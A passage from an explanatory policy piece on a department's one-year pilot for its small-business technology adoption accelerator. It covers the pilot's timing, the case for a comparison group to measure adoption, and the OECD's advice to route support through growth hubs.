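The department's separate one-year pilot will come closer to testing the accelerator's basic idea, that public bodies and companies can achieve more by working together. Business Quarter reports that companies could contribute promotion, training and mentoring. Applications from potential delivery partners close on 11 December, but the budget and the number of firms the pilot will support are not yet public.

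A useful test would give some firms only the accelerator's web page and others an adviser to guide them through the same offers. If the second group adopted much more, the department would know that firms had needed an adviser's help. Without a comparison, the department could not tell whether the accelerator had raised adoption, as with the growth hubs, because the firms that joined might have been about to adopt something anyway.

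The pilot should also avoid becoming another separate scheme that owners have to find. The OECD warns that its own proposals could make support more confusing if the government ran them as separate programmes with different names, rules and application forms. It suggests using growth hubs as a single entry point, with shared data so that firms don't have to give the same information to each programme.

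The department expects to choose who gets the funding in early February 2027, and the financial year starts in April. Both dates fall before either of Verian's contracts ends, so unless the researchers share early findings, the department will have to design the pilot without knowing whether consultants did better than workshops.

A year is also short for measuring adoption. If a café joined in October 2027 and took a six-month discount, it would start paying full price in April 2028, just after the pilot's financial year ended. The department would need to check again that autumn whether the café was still using the software.
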